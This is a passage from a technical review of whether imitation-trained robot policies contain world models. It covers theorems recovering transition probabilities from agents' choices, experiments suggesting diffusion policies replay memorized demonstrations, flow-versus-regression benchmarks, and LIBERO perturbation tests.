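- turn the wrist right, then push the mug from the spot ten times, with the mug tipping over more than k times.

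The robot starts by turning its wrist, which commits it to one of the options but has no effect on the mug. It puts the mug back after each push, and there is no time limit. It can't influence how often the mug tips, because the goal prescribes the push and every push carries the same risk. Its only real decision is which way to turn its wrist, and it does best by picking the option more likely to come true.

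| k | Chance of at most k tips | Chance of more than k tips | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The outsider raises k one step at a time and watches for the change. An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 3, and dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. (The published algorithm first subtracts half a push, which makes little difference when there are many pushes.) Ten pushes allow only a rough estimate, since a true probability of 0.33 would also produce a switch at 3. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 30 if the probability were 0.3 and at 33 if it were 0.33.

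An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it may choose an option that is half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

The outsider repeats this for every state, action and possible next state. The goals can prescribe actions that the agent would never choose for itself, so the procedure recovers a forward model rather than only on-policy predictions.

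### How accurate the recovered model is

Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each trial takes two sub-goals, one to reach the spot and push, and one for the outcome. The first action adds one more, so ten pushes need a depth of 21. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the bound is as follows.

| Goal depth n | Complete trials | Largest possible error |
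|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 24 | 0.10 |

The first row is uninformative, because a guess of 0.5 can never be off by more than 0.5. Halving the error takes about four times the depth. Greater depth can also offset a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.96, which needs to succeed only 4% as often as the best possible agent, would reach the 0.10 bound at a depth of about 1,180. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with any failure rate below 1 must have learned an accurate model if that rate holds for deep enough goals.

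If an action always or never has a given result, P(1 − P) is zero and so is the error. One trial is enough, since one of the two options is impossible and an agent with δ below 1 can't choose it. The probabilities of rare outcomes are much harder to recover. With 24 trials, an optimal robot bets that an outcome won't happen in any of them whenever its probability is below about 2.8%, so the outsider's estimate is zero. A robot could therefore succeed at these goals as often as possible while treating a 2% chance of a spill as zero.

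Richens and colleagues also compare their result with the earlier theorem and find that an agent needs less knowledge to handle new goals than to handle shifts. For the robot that sorted washed and unwashed mugs, a forward model gives the probability that a mug will be both washed and wet at the next step. The model doesn't have to represent whether washing causes the wetness, but the robot had to know this to handle interventions on either one.

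### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They then used a simplified version of the algorithm to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error for some of the combinations.

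| Goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

For comparison, guessing zero for every transition would give an average error of 0.05 if the average includes transitions that never happen, and at least 0.2 if it includes only those that do.

None of the agents met the theorem's premise. At every depth, they failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the bound guaranteed nothing. The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate models from the more experienced agents, whose average failure rates were low. This suggests the worst-case condition is stricter than necessary for the algorithm to work.

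But every agent in the experiment had an explicit model. It estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates, although the extraction algorithm was given only the agent's choices. The results therefore show that the extraction works when there is a model to extract, but not that imitation, or any other training without an explicit model, produces one. For agents with 500 steps of experience, deeper goals hardly reduced the error, as one would expect if the algorithm was recovering the agent's own inaccurate estimates. Richens and colleagues also prove a variant of the theorem for this case: if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the algorithm returns that model, whether or not it is accurate.

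### Goals that end after one step

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, where the first action must lead straight to an acceptable state. Such an agent can be optimal without knowing any transition probability, because it only has to know which action is best for each goal. If a robot has two ways to push a mug and both tip it equally often, either push is optimal, whether they tip it 1% or 99% of the time. Any set of optimal choices would still be optimal in a world where all actions have the same chance of producing each outcome, whatever that chance is, so the choices place no limits on any individual probability.

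Even when the actions have different effects, a single choice reveals only how they compare. If a robot's goal is to keep a mug upright and it chooses a gentle push over a hard one, the risks of tipping it could be 1% and 90%, or 49% and 51%.

The theorem concerns how far ahead an agent's goals reach. A cloned policy trained on single actions can still pursue a distant goal, such as making a bed, so training it that way doesn't mean it lacks a model.

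The linear cart's clone also pursued only one-step goals, but there the outsider could recover the dynamics by assuming they were linear. Richens and colleagues don't assume any such form, so they need separate goals for every transition. Their procedure would detect the saturating motor that misled the outsider earlier. If we divided the track into a finite number of positions, one goal could prescribe u = 1 at x = 1 and make the agent bet on whether the cart lands at 2 or 3.

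### Relaxing the assumptions

Two papers from 2026 remove some of the restrictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose at random. The outsider now looks for the value of k at which the agent's more probable first action changes. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin over every either-or goal succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker, with the largest possible error rising from 0.10 to about 0.19 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and 24 trials.

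Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original proof requires the agent to handle goals such as "at most three tips in ten pushes", which allows 176 different sequences of outcomes. Each new goal allows only two, a run of tips or a run of pushes without a tip. For example, the robot might have to bet on either one tip of the mug, which has probability 0.3, or s pushes in a row that leave the mug upright. Three upright pushes have probability 0.34 and four have probability 0.24, so an optimal robot bets on the upright run when s = 3 and on the tip when s = 4. From these two choices alone, the outsider can infer that the probability of a tip is between 0.276 and 0.318. The number of goals per transition grows only linearly with the length of the runs, and the error falls faster than in the original bound.

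Cifuentes's most surprising result is that the theorem still holds when the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same. This is because the goals have no time limit. A blindfolded robot that moves at random will eventually push the mug from the marked spot ten times, and nothing it could do would improve the odds. The first choice is again the only one that matters, and to make it well the robot must know how likely the mug is to tip. Cifuentes notes that the robot could achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it had. The result depends on describing goals in terms of the true state. If the goals concerned only what the robot observes, a fully blindfolded robot would not need to know anything about mugs. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

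Nayebi replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the goals that the outsider uses, which brings the theory closer to the experiment with 20 states. Agents may again choose at random. One instance of the bound on the average error is

1.73/√n + 1.5·δ̄,

plus a small term of order 1/n, where n is now the number of trials and δ̄ the average failure rate. Deeper goals shrink the first term but not the second. An agent with a low average failure rate can still be badly wrong about a few transitions, and no amount of depth rules this out.

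Nayebi also proves that no one can recover the answers to some counterfactual questions, even from an agent that is optimal at all of the outsider's goals. Suppose a robot pushes a mug from the left and it stays upright, and we want to know whether the same mug would have tipped if pushed from the right. A push from either side tips half of all mugs, and every trial uses a fresh mug. In one world, half of the mugs tip whichever side they are pushed from, and the other half never tip. In another, half tip only when pushed from the left, and the other half only when pushed from the right. The mug would have stayed upright in the first world and tipped in the second, yet P(s' | s, a) is identical in both. A forward model, as defined here, does not have to answer such questions.

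For agents that see only part of their environment, Nayebi uses goals about observations. The agent bets on whether a prescribed sequence of actions will lead to a certain observation, and the sequence then runs. An agent with a low average failure rate must bet correctly on most questions that are not close to a coin toss. These bets don't reveal the probabilities, since an agent should bet on the observation whether its chance is 60% or 90%. The outsider can recover the probabilities by having the agent choose between that bet and a lottery with known odds, then varying the odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

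The same approach shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose two opaque mugs look identical, but someone filled one of them a minute ago. A certain push tips the full mug with probability 0.25 and the empty one with probability 0.75. A policy that sees only the present image must make the same bet on both, so its average failure rate on this pair of questions is at least one third. To do better, it has to remember which mug was filled. A strictly reactive policy can therefore meet Nayebi's condition only where the present observation contains everything that would change a confident bet.

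### Agents that are competent at only some things

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider the classes of goals in these theorems unnatural and study a more ordinary agent, one that maximizes a single reward. Their paper, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measures how much an outsider learns about the environment from seeing an optimal policy. The outsider starts out considering all transition probabilities equally likely. With N states and m actions, the policy conveys exactly N·log₂ m bits, for any reward that depends on the state and is not the same everywhere.

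The proof uses the fact that swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another policy is best. By this symmetry, each of the m^N possible policies is best in an equal share of environments, so learning which policy is best rules out all but 1/m^N of the environments.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy provides about a fortieth of a bit for each. An optimal policy for one task thus contains information about the dynamics, but only exactly as many bits as it takes to list the best action in each state. Harwood and colleagues assume a deterministic policy with no memory and a full view of the state, and they leave suboptimal policies to later work.

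Agents that are good at only some things fall between those that can handle one reward and those that can handle every possible goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that all realistic agents are of this middle kind. They also prove that a deterministic policy without memory can't keep its failure rate under a fixed limit below 1 at every depth unless it is optimal. For example, a robot that completes each sub-goal 99 times in 100, where the best robot never fails, will complete a sequence of 69 sub-goals less than half the time. Greater depth therefore can't make up indefinitely for an imperfect reactive policy's high failure rate, although the original bound seemed to allow this.

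Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on how often a push tips the mug, one can infer the probability of tipping accurately from its choices, whatever it does elsewhere. In one comparison at a horizon of 100, their error bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original theorem. Deciding which transitions to certify requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or measurements, so the method can check an agent's implied beliefs against known physics but can't discover unknown physics from the agent. They also prove that when an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behavior would count as competent.

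They illustrated this in a 625-cell maze with an agent that planned using its own incomplete map. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the target objects lay at uncertified ones. As in Richens and colleagues' experiment, the agent had an explicit model from the start.

The version of the theorem closest to robot instructions is in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026), which proves that agents able to achieve a set of basic intents expressed in language, such as picking up a block whatever the larger task, must have a partial world model. The model predicts the state after a whole skill, such as "pick up the block", has finished, and only for situations where the skill is likely to work. For example, it covers picking up the block when the gripper is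 beside it, but not when the robot is across the room and can't reach it.

Knowing when a skill will work is useful for planning, but it may not be much of a forward model of individual movements. Predicting the result of "pick up the mug" is close to on-policy prediction, because the policy chooses all the movements used to carry out the instruction. Khetarpal and colleagues' tabletop experiments didn't test for knowledge of individual movements, because they took the low-level skills as given and used a language model to predict the results.

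### Whether the theorem applies to cloned policies

A cloned policy does not meet the theorem's premises as they stand. An instruction such as "Put the mug on the plate" doesn't require the policy to bet on how often a push will tip a mug. One could put such a bet into words and give it to a VLA, but ordinary demonstrations don't teach a policy to show which side of a bet it chooses by turning its wrist, so an outsider would learn nothing about mugs from the turn. This failure would not show that the policy has no model. Richens and colleagues accept that their algorithm can miss knowledge in an agent that fails at the required goals for other reasons, such as poor planning.

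The theorem's assumptions about the physical environment also fit robots badly. A robot's surroundings vary continuously, so a mug never returns to exactly the same state for a second trial. Dividing the world into cells makes the number of states finite but very large. Ten objects that can each be in ten places have ten billion possible arrangements. Some actions also have permanent effects. A mug that falls off the counter and shatters can't be restored, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover environments with breakable mugs, even though such a fall is the kind of consequence we would most want a robot to predict.

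Richens and colleagues partly answer the objection that they demand too much. They state the theorem for all composite goals up to a certain depth, but the proof uses only about n simple ones for each transition. With 20 states, 5 actions and 24 thresholds, that makes 48,000 goals, which is a large number but a tiny fraction of the possible goals. They think other sets of simple tasks would probably also be enough, and propose identifying them as future work.

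If ordinary household instructions were such a set, the theorem would be directly relevant to cloned policies. One reason to doubt this is that household instructions name an outcome and leave the action to the policy, whereas the goals in the proof prescribe the action and vary the outcome. A policy can therefore follow every household instruction without revealing what its unused actions would do. Instructions that offer a choice of method are somewhat closer to the goals in the proof. If a robot may carry cups on a tray or one by one, and reliably picks the safer method as the number of cups changes, its choices reveal how the two risks compare. To recover the size of each risk, an outsider would need something like Nayebi's lotteries, or an assumption about the form of the dynamics, as with the cart.

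If operators did demonstrate the bets, they would turn the robot's wrist right for thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 and left for higher ones, because they know from experience that the push tips the mug about three times in ten. A clone that memorized these responses would pass the outsider's test, as a lookup table could in the earlier theorem, and the outsider would recover a probability of 0.3.

Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan or for anything else. They add that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode the model too, since the policy is a function of its activations. This holds for the activations taken together across all the goals the outsider presents. On a single pass, the network handles one goal and only has to produce one first action. It may represent that three is enough to switch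 without representing the probability, 0.3, so a probe for the probability during that pass could find nothing, even in an agent that meets every premise of the theorem.

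## Experiments on whether diffusion and flow policies act as lookup tables

A table of stored answers could pass the tests behind both theorems without predicting anything, and some roboticists suspect that many cloned policies work much like tables. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* for diffusion policies, which produce an action chunk by gradually removing noise from a random one. Engineers typically train such a policy on 50 to 200 demonstrations of one task, using a network with more than 100 million parameters, and keep training after the error on held-out demonstrations has started to rise. In most of machine learning, that rise is a sign that a network is memorizing its examples and will do badly on new ones, yet the robots work well. He and colleagues propose that the network does memorize the recorded action sequences, and that this is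 enough because it finds the training image most like the current one and replays the actions that go with it.

### Thirty cups

To test the idea, He and colleagues trained a standard diffusion policy to grasp a cup. They recorded 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place, so the policy never saw two ways of grasping it in the same place. The places were spread evenly over the workspace except for an empty square in the middle. The robot had a fixed camera and one on its wrist.

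They then ran four tests. In the first three, they put the cup between training positions, moved it slowly across the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. In the fourth, they left the cup in a training position and added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. A policy that generalized over actions should blend its recorded movements when the cup is between two positions, get worse as the cup moves away from familiar places, and move erratically when shown a picture of a cat.

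To measure replay, they compared the path the policy produced with every path in the training data. If d₁ is the average distance from the new path to the closest recorded path, and d₁₂ is the distance between the two closest recorded paths, the similarity score is

S = 1 − d₁/d₁₂.

If the two closest recorded paths are 4 cm apart, an exact replay of one scores 1.0, a path 0.2 cm from the nearer one scores 0.95, and a path halfway between them scores 0.5.

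In all four tests, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its training sequences. When the cup was between positions, the policy's path closely matched one of the four neighboring demonstrations. With unfamiliar images, it repeated the same one or two sequences, and it made a recognizable cup grasp even when shown the cat and dog pictures. Conference slides by He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026), also titled *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, report similarly close matches in simulated tasks.

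The score measures resemblance to the recordings, and He and colleagues do not claim that the replayed actions were the right ones. Replay also does not show how the policy selects a sequence, which it might do by predicting the outcome of each option. The result is therefore compatible with a forward model, but it weakens the argument that a competent policy must have one, because choosing among 30 stored grasps only requires recognizing roughly where the cup is.

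### A policy built as a table

If a diffusion policy acts as a lookup table, an actual lookup table should be able to replace it. Jyothish Pari and colleagues had already built something close to one in 2021. Their policy, VINN, uses a learned image representation to find the most similar moments in the demonstrations and outputs a weighted average of the actions recorded there.

The Action Lookup Table (ALT) of He and colleagues has an encoder that turns the two camera images, and optionally the gripper's pose, into a short list of numbers, called a code. The encoder learns, without using the actions, to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same recorded moment and dissimilar codes to different moments. The table then stores the code of every recorded moment. When the robot runs, ALT finds the stored code most similar to the current one and follows that demonstration from that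 point, with no averaging. If even the best match falls below a threshold, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar and the robot does something safe.

| Policy | Finds the right demonstration | Completes the grasp | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor, comparing raw pixels | 100% | 63% | 0.09 s |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 100% | 2.65 s |
| ALT | 100% | 100% | 0.009 s |

ALT needed 0.34% of the diffusion policy's time and 0.85% of its memory (45.5 MB against 5.3 GB). The diffusion policy picked the right demonstration in five of seven scenes with distractors. With a fairly loose threshold, ALT also picked the right demonstration in five and flagged the other two scenes as unfamiliar.

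The perfect grasping scores come from cups in training positions, where replay should succeed. They show that a lookup table is sufficient for this task, but not that the diffusion network works as one. The pixel-matching policy identified every demonstration correctly and still failed more than a third of its grasps, so the failure of one table does not mean that every table would fail.

He and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments used small datasets. They illustrate the effect of dataset size with a network that learns to generate points on a star-shaped outline. A large network trained on 20 points reproduced those points, while the same network trained on 100,000 points drew the whole star. Between these extremes, the network could fill in parts of a shape where the training points were close together, even when it failed to recover the rest. In a workshop version of the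 paper, they say larger datasets may likewise lead diffusion policies to generalize over actions, though they considered this beyond the state of the art.

A later version of the study, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (2026), limits the claim further by comparing three kinds of policy on the same data. The diffusion policy replayed its training actions. ACT, a transformer that also outputs action chunks, interpolated between them but performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a large pretrained VLA from NVIDIA, interpolated and performed well in unfamiliar scenes, though the slides by He and colleagues describe its behavior there as a mixture of interpolation and memorization. Since ACT interpolated after training on the same demonstrations, a shortage of data cannot fully explain why the diffusion policy replayed them.

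### Why one policy replays and another blends

Part of the reason may be mathematical. If an observation occurs once in the training data, with action a, the velocity field that minimizes the flow-matching loss for that observation is (a − a_t)/(1 − t), where a_t is the partly denoised action at time t. This field points toward a from everywhere, so every starting noise ends at the recorded action. Diffusion has the same property. A regression policy that fits its data perfectly also reproduces the recorded action, so the methods agree on training observations.

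They can differ on observations that fall between the recorded ones. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, work out what a diffusion policy would do if it used the stored demonstrations directly, with no neural network. They give each recorded action a weight

w_i ∝ exp(−d_i²/2h²),

where d_i is the distance between the current observation and the i-th recorded one, and h sets how quickly influence fades with distance. With h = 1, a recording at distance 1 gets 98% of the weight and one at distance 3 gets 2%. Without further smoothing, the diffusion process then samples one of the recorded actions with these probabilities.

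Suppose a cup stands halfway between two training positions, for which the demonstrator reached 30 cm and 40 cm, so the two recordings have equal weight. A policy that samples between them will reach either 30 cm or 40 cm, which is replay. A regression policy with the same weights would minimize its squared error by averaging the two and reaching 35 cm, which is interpolation.

ACT may behave more like the regression policy. Its hidden variable could let it represent several alternative actions, but Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that a strong enough regularization term removes that ability. They think ACT's default setting is probably strong enough to do this, in which case ACT would tend to average nearby demonstrations. Applying this to the cup experiment is conjecture, because trained networks fit their data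 imperfectly and their smoothness affects their output between examples.

Mishra and Manchester add such smoothness deliberately. When they compute the direction in which to revise a draft action, they average over small random changes to the draft. This draws the result towards averages of nearby recorded actions. Their policy has no trained parameters. The table compares it with exact replay and with two diffusion networks on four simulated tasks. In all four, the policies receive the positions of the gripper and objects. In Can, the robot moves a can to a bin, and in Square, it fits a square nut over a peg. Transport requires two arms to work together, and Tool-Hang requires very precise insertion.

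| Policy | Can | Square | Transport | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays the nearest recording | 2% | 14% | 1% | 7% |
| Blends recordings, no training | 29% | 80% | 59% | 20% |
| Diffusion network (convolutional) | 96% | 93% | 82% | 30% |
| Diffusion network (transformer) | 100% | 89% | 84% | 87% |

The policy in the second row interpolates and often succeeds, but it consists of recorded pairs of observations and actions and a formula for weighting them. It never computes a next state, and it ignores the order of the observations. Evidence that a policy such as GR00T interpolates between actions is therefore evidence against pure replay, but not evidence that the policy predicts what its actions will do.

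### Flow against regression on 28 benchmarks

If flow and diffusion policies succeeded because they reproduce the full distribution of the demonstrators' actions, neither a lookup table nor a regression policy, which gives a single answer, should match them. Pan and colleagues tested this on 28 common benchmarks, with inputs ranging from object positions to camera images, 3D point clouds and language instructions. They used the same network architectures for the regression policies as for the flow policies, replacing the noise with zeros and fixing t at 0. They also fine-tuned π0 as both a flow policy and a regression policy on LIBERO, a suite of 130 simulated tasks.

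Regression did about as well as flow on most benchmarks. Flow was clearly better on only a few high-precision tasks, such as Tool-Hang. Earlier comparisons often favored flow and diffusion because these policies also used better architectures.

The usual explanation for flow's remaining advantage is multimodality. If demonstrators sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, regression averages the two and may hit it, while a flow policy can choose a side. Pan and colleagues tested this explanation in situations where separate options seemed most likely, such as when a T-shaped block could equally well be pushed around either side. They sampled many actions for the same observation and found a single cluster. They also replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which should sharply reduce success if the samples included both left and right. Success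 fell only from 97% to 95% at pushing the block and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang. They then created demonstrations with only one possible action per observation by running a trained flow policy without noise. Flow policies trained on these demonstrations still outperformed regression policies, though their lead shrank from 20 percentage points to 8.

In the test with averages, the policies seem to owe little of their success to any dynamics they learned by reproducing a demonstrator's wobbles and corrections, the possibility suggested earlier. The wobbles and corrections largely cancel in an average of 64 chunks, yet the robot does almost as well with that average.

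Pan and colleagues suspect that multiple modes are rare because observations have so many dimensions. Two demonstrators seldom act differently in nearly the same recorded situation, so a policy can learn one action per observation and switch quickly as the observation changes. In a simulated kitchen where people had done the chores in various orders, regression policies produced about as many different orders as flow policies. A lookup policy would behave similarly, returning one answer per stored observation and switching abruptly between neighbors. Pan and colleagues did not report the equivalent of a similarity score, so their tests don't show whether the sampled actions clustered tightly around a stored chunk or were new.

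Independent work supports their finding about benchmarks. Datres and colleagues grouped similar observations in each of five standard simulation datasets and estimated that an average of about 1.0 to 1.2 distinct kinds of action followed, depending on the dataset. They then recorded demonstrations of two clearly different ways to grasp tissue with a real surgical robot. A policy trained by regression averaged the two and never succeeded, while a policy that had collapsed onto one of them succeeded 85% of the time. A robot can therefore do well without representing every option, as long as it consistently follows one. Replay guarantees this because each stored chunk is a complete movement that a person once made.

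### A two-step policy that matches flow

To find out where flow's advantage on precise tasks comes from, Pan and colleagues built a policy that makes two passes through the same network. On the first pass, the network receives the observation and outputs a draft action. On the second, it receives the observation and 0.9 times the draft, and outputs the final action. In training, the second pass starts from a slightly noisy copy of the demonstrator's action instead of the draft, and the loss compares both outputs with the true action a:

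E ‖π(o, 0, t = 0) − a‖² + E ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, t = 0.9) − a‖².

The resulting policy has no randomness when the robot runs, so it cannot represent a distribution of actions. It still matched flow across the benchmarks, with two passes instead of nine. On Tool-Hang it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with about 54% for versions with only the noise or only the second pass, and 42% for a version that kept both but removed the loss on the first output. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, fine-tuned versions of π0 succeeded 78.0% of the time with regression, 81.6% with flow and 82.2% with the two-step method.

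The network is trained to turn a corrupted copy of the right action back into the right action. It never receives any information about what its draft would have caused, so the training doesn't support reading the second pass as a small planning step in which the network imagines the result of its draft and improves it.

### Manifold adherence

On the precise tasks, flow, regression and the two-step policy predicted held-out demonstrations about equally well, although their success rates differed. In one comparison, a flow network's success on Tool-Hang rose from 36% to 58% as the number of steps increased from one to nine, while its held-out error stayed at 0.053.

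This weakens a conclusion that He and colleagues drew from a side experiment, that overfitting was necessary for good performance. They found that a diffusion policy with the lowest held-out error still could not reproduce its training actions accurately. The policy clearly needed more training, but if held-out error has so little to do with success, a rise in it is poor evidence that a policy has begun to memorize.

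Pan and colleagues propose that what matters is how a policy behaves slightly off the demonstrated route. In simulation, they added noise to a demonstrator's action, let the robot execute it, and asked each policy for an action in the resulting state. They then found the k most similar states in the training data and collected the actions recorded there in a matrix A. The off-manifold norm of the policy's action a is its distance from the nearest linear combination of those recorded actions:

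min_c ‖a − Ac‖.

A policy with a low norm has good "manifold adherence". Suppose an action consists of a forward and a sideways movement, and the demonstrators pushed a peg straight into a hole at various speeds in all the similar states. Every combination of their actions then has the form (c, 0). The actions (1.5, 0.3) and (10, 0.3) both have a norm of 0.3, although the second is far too fast.

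On Tool-Hang, only the flow and two-step policies had low norms. Pan and colleagues conjecture that this helps because some errors matter more than others. For example, a sideways error may jam the peg, while a change of speed may be harmless. They could not explain why refining an action in steps improves adherence, but showed that simple regularization in a linear model does not produce this improvement.

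A policy can adhere to the manifold, and so appear to understand physics, without representing what a sideways push would do. The demonstrators avoided the errors with the worst consequences, so a policy that keeps to their kinds of movement seems to avoid them too. A lookup policy would score perfectly on manifold adherence because the nearest recorded action is one of the columns of A, and so would any blend of the recorded actions. The measure therefore cannot distinguish replay from interpolation or detect a forward model.

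### The nearest-neighbor test

In an appendix, Pan and colleagues accept that the lookup hypothesis may hold for simple tasks such as Can, but argue that it cannot explain success on tasks that need more precision and contact. Their evidence is a test of VINN, the 2021 nearest-neighbor policy, on Tool-Hang. VINN received object positions instead of images and averaged the actions from the five nearest recordings.

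| Actions per chunk | VINN's success on Tool-Hang |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 16 | 12% |
| 32 | 2% |

Even the best result is far below those of regression and flow. Pan and colleagues conclude that linear combinations of recorded actions cannot directly produce the right action in this task. They still consider such combinations a rough guide to what expert actions look like, so they use them in the off-manifold norm.

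The test rules out only the lookup table that VINN used here, which measured distance between object positions and blended five action sequences. In the proposal by He and colleagues, a diffusion policy instead finds the closest training image in a learned latent space and replays a single sequence. VINN's failure could mean that Tool-Hang requires actions no demonstrator performed, or that VINN picked the wrong recordings. Mishra and Manchester favor the second explanation for their own policy's shortfalls, since they find that weighted averages of robot actions are often reasonable and that the bottleneck is judging which observations are alike. In their tests, replaying the nearest recording succeeded only 2% of the time on Can, which also casts doubt on the concession about that task. They suspect that Can was hard for their own method because the can starts in a wide range of positions.

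Neither study reports the similarity score for a trained flow policy on Tool-Hang, which would be a more decisive test. If the policy's successful insertions all closely matched recorded chunks, a lookup table with a better measure of similarity could explain them. If some did not, the policy would have to be producing new movements, possibly by interpolating.

### How a table corrects its errors

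A lookup policy can recover from mistakes if it observes its state often enough, although people often take recovery as a sign that a robot knows what it is doing. For example, a table can control the cart in World 1, where x' = x + 2u, with an entry every 0.25 units that stores the demonstrator's action, −0.5x. If the cart starts at 1.1, the nearest entry is 1, so the table outputs −0.5 and the cart moves to 0.1. The nearest entry is then 0, so the cart stops there. If someone knocks it to 0.8, the table uses the entry for 0.75 and the cart moves to 0.05. The cart always ends up within 0.125 of the mark, although no recording included the knock. The same table also works in World 2, where its commands have different effects.

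The remaining error depends on the spacing of the entries, which suggests why tables do well with cups and badly with Tool-Hang. A gripper that opens wider than the cup can tolerate an error of a centimeter or so, but a precise insertion cannot. If six numbers describe the state, halving the spacing takes 2⁶, or 64, times as many entries. A network that interpolates well can do without most of those extra entries, which is a good reason to expect large policies to do more than replay. But size alone does not guarantee it. In the pen-holder experiment, π0 appeared to replay memorized trajectories when it received its own pose.

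Mishra and Manchester tested their untrained policy on a real robot, using only demonstrations recorded in simulation. The robot had to push a T-shaped block to a target, and it looked at the block again after each chunk of actions. It succeeded in 72% of 25 attempts. Some failures occurred when the policy chose pushes that had worked in simulation because of a wall that the real table didn't have. A forward model learned from the same simulation could have made the same mistake, so the successes are more informative. Friction on the real table was visibly different from friction in the simulation, and the policy had no way to represent friction. When a push moved the block too far or not far enough, the robot looked again and pushed from wherever the block had stopped. Coping with different physics in this way doesn't show that a policy can predict the effect of a push.

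## Tests that move objects or change their weight

A tester can change the scene so that a familiar action would have a different result, then check whether the policy chooses a different action. This is a harder test than checking whether the policy can correct a misjudged push. Suppose a policy reaches for a mug because it predicts that closing the gripper there will secure the handle. If someone moves the mug 10 cm to the left, the usual reach would miss it, so the policy should reach further left. If someone fills the mug with sand, it might slip during the usual lift, so the policy should grip harder or lift more slowly.

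Moving a mug mainly tests perception and generalization. The camera shows the mug's new position, and a policy that has learned to reach towards mugs can respond correctly without predicting the result, so success is weak evidence for a forward model. Changing the mug's weight tests knowledge of dynamics more directly, because the same movement now has a different effect on a mug in the same place. But failure on this test is weak evidence against a forward model, because the camera can't show how heavy an opaque mug is, and even a perfect forward model doesn't help a robot that doesn't know the weight.

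### Rearranging familiar scenes

Most of these experiments modify LIBERO, the suite of simulated tasks mentioned earlier. Researchers usually test policies on four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations, and in the test scenes the objects are almost exactly where they were in the demonstrations. Many VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time, but a policy that had memorized the demonstrations might succeed as often.

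*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of the tasks at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. When the objects' positions changed, π0 and OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, failed completely. π0.5 did better, but it succeeded only 38% of the time in Goal, its best group of tasks.

The mistakes looked like replays of movements from training. Asked to pick up a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer in the scene, a policy reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. When alphabet soup stood there instead, the policy picked up the soup. It made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. A policy that chose the empty grasp for its expected result would have to predict a bottle in the gripper from an image with no bottle in it.

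*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested policies under seven kinds of change. Several coped well with extra objects in the scene but did much worse when the target moved. π0 succeeded 94% of the time without changes, 70% with layout changes, 16% with a new camera position and 7% when the arm started in a different pose. The change of pose is especially relevant because LIBERO's actions mostly command small displacements of the gripper, so the same commands take it to a different place if the arm starts somewhere else. π0 usually failed to compensate. This fits the pen-holder experiment, in which π0 seemed to use the arm's pose as a cue for a memorized trajectory.

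Newer policies score higher. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an average of 87.8% across the seven changes for its own policy and 85.7% for π0.5, though large rearrangements remained difficult. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Success All You Need?* that these averages can hide changes in behavior. In one successful attempt with a new camera angle, π0.5 dropped a bowl and had to pick it up again.

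### Instructions that trigger stored motions

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, examined what π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a recent version of NVIDIA's VLA, did when they failed, which a low success rate doesn't show. They separated changes that leave the usual motion correct from changes that require a different motion. They also fixed an error in LIBERO-PRO's released code, which had given policies the old instruction even when scoring them on a new task. The table averages their results over the four groups of tasks.

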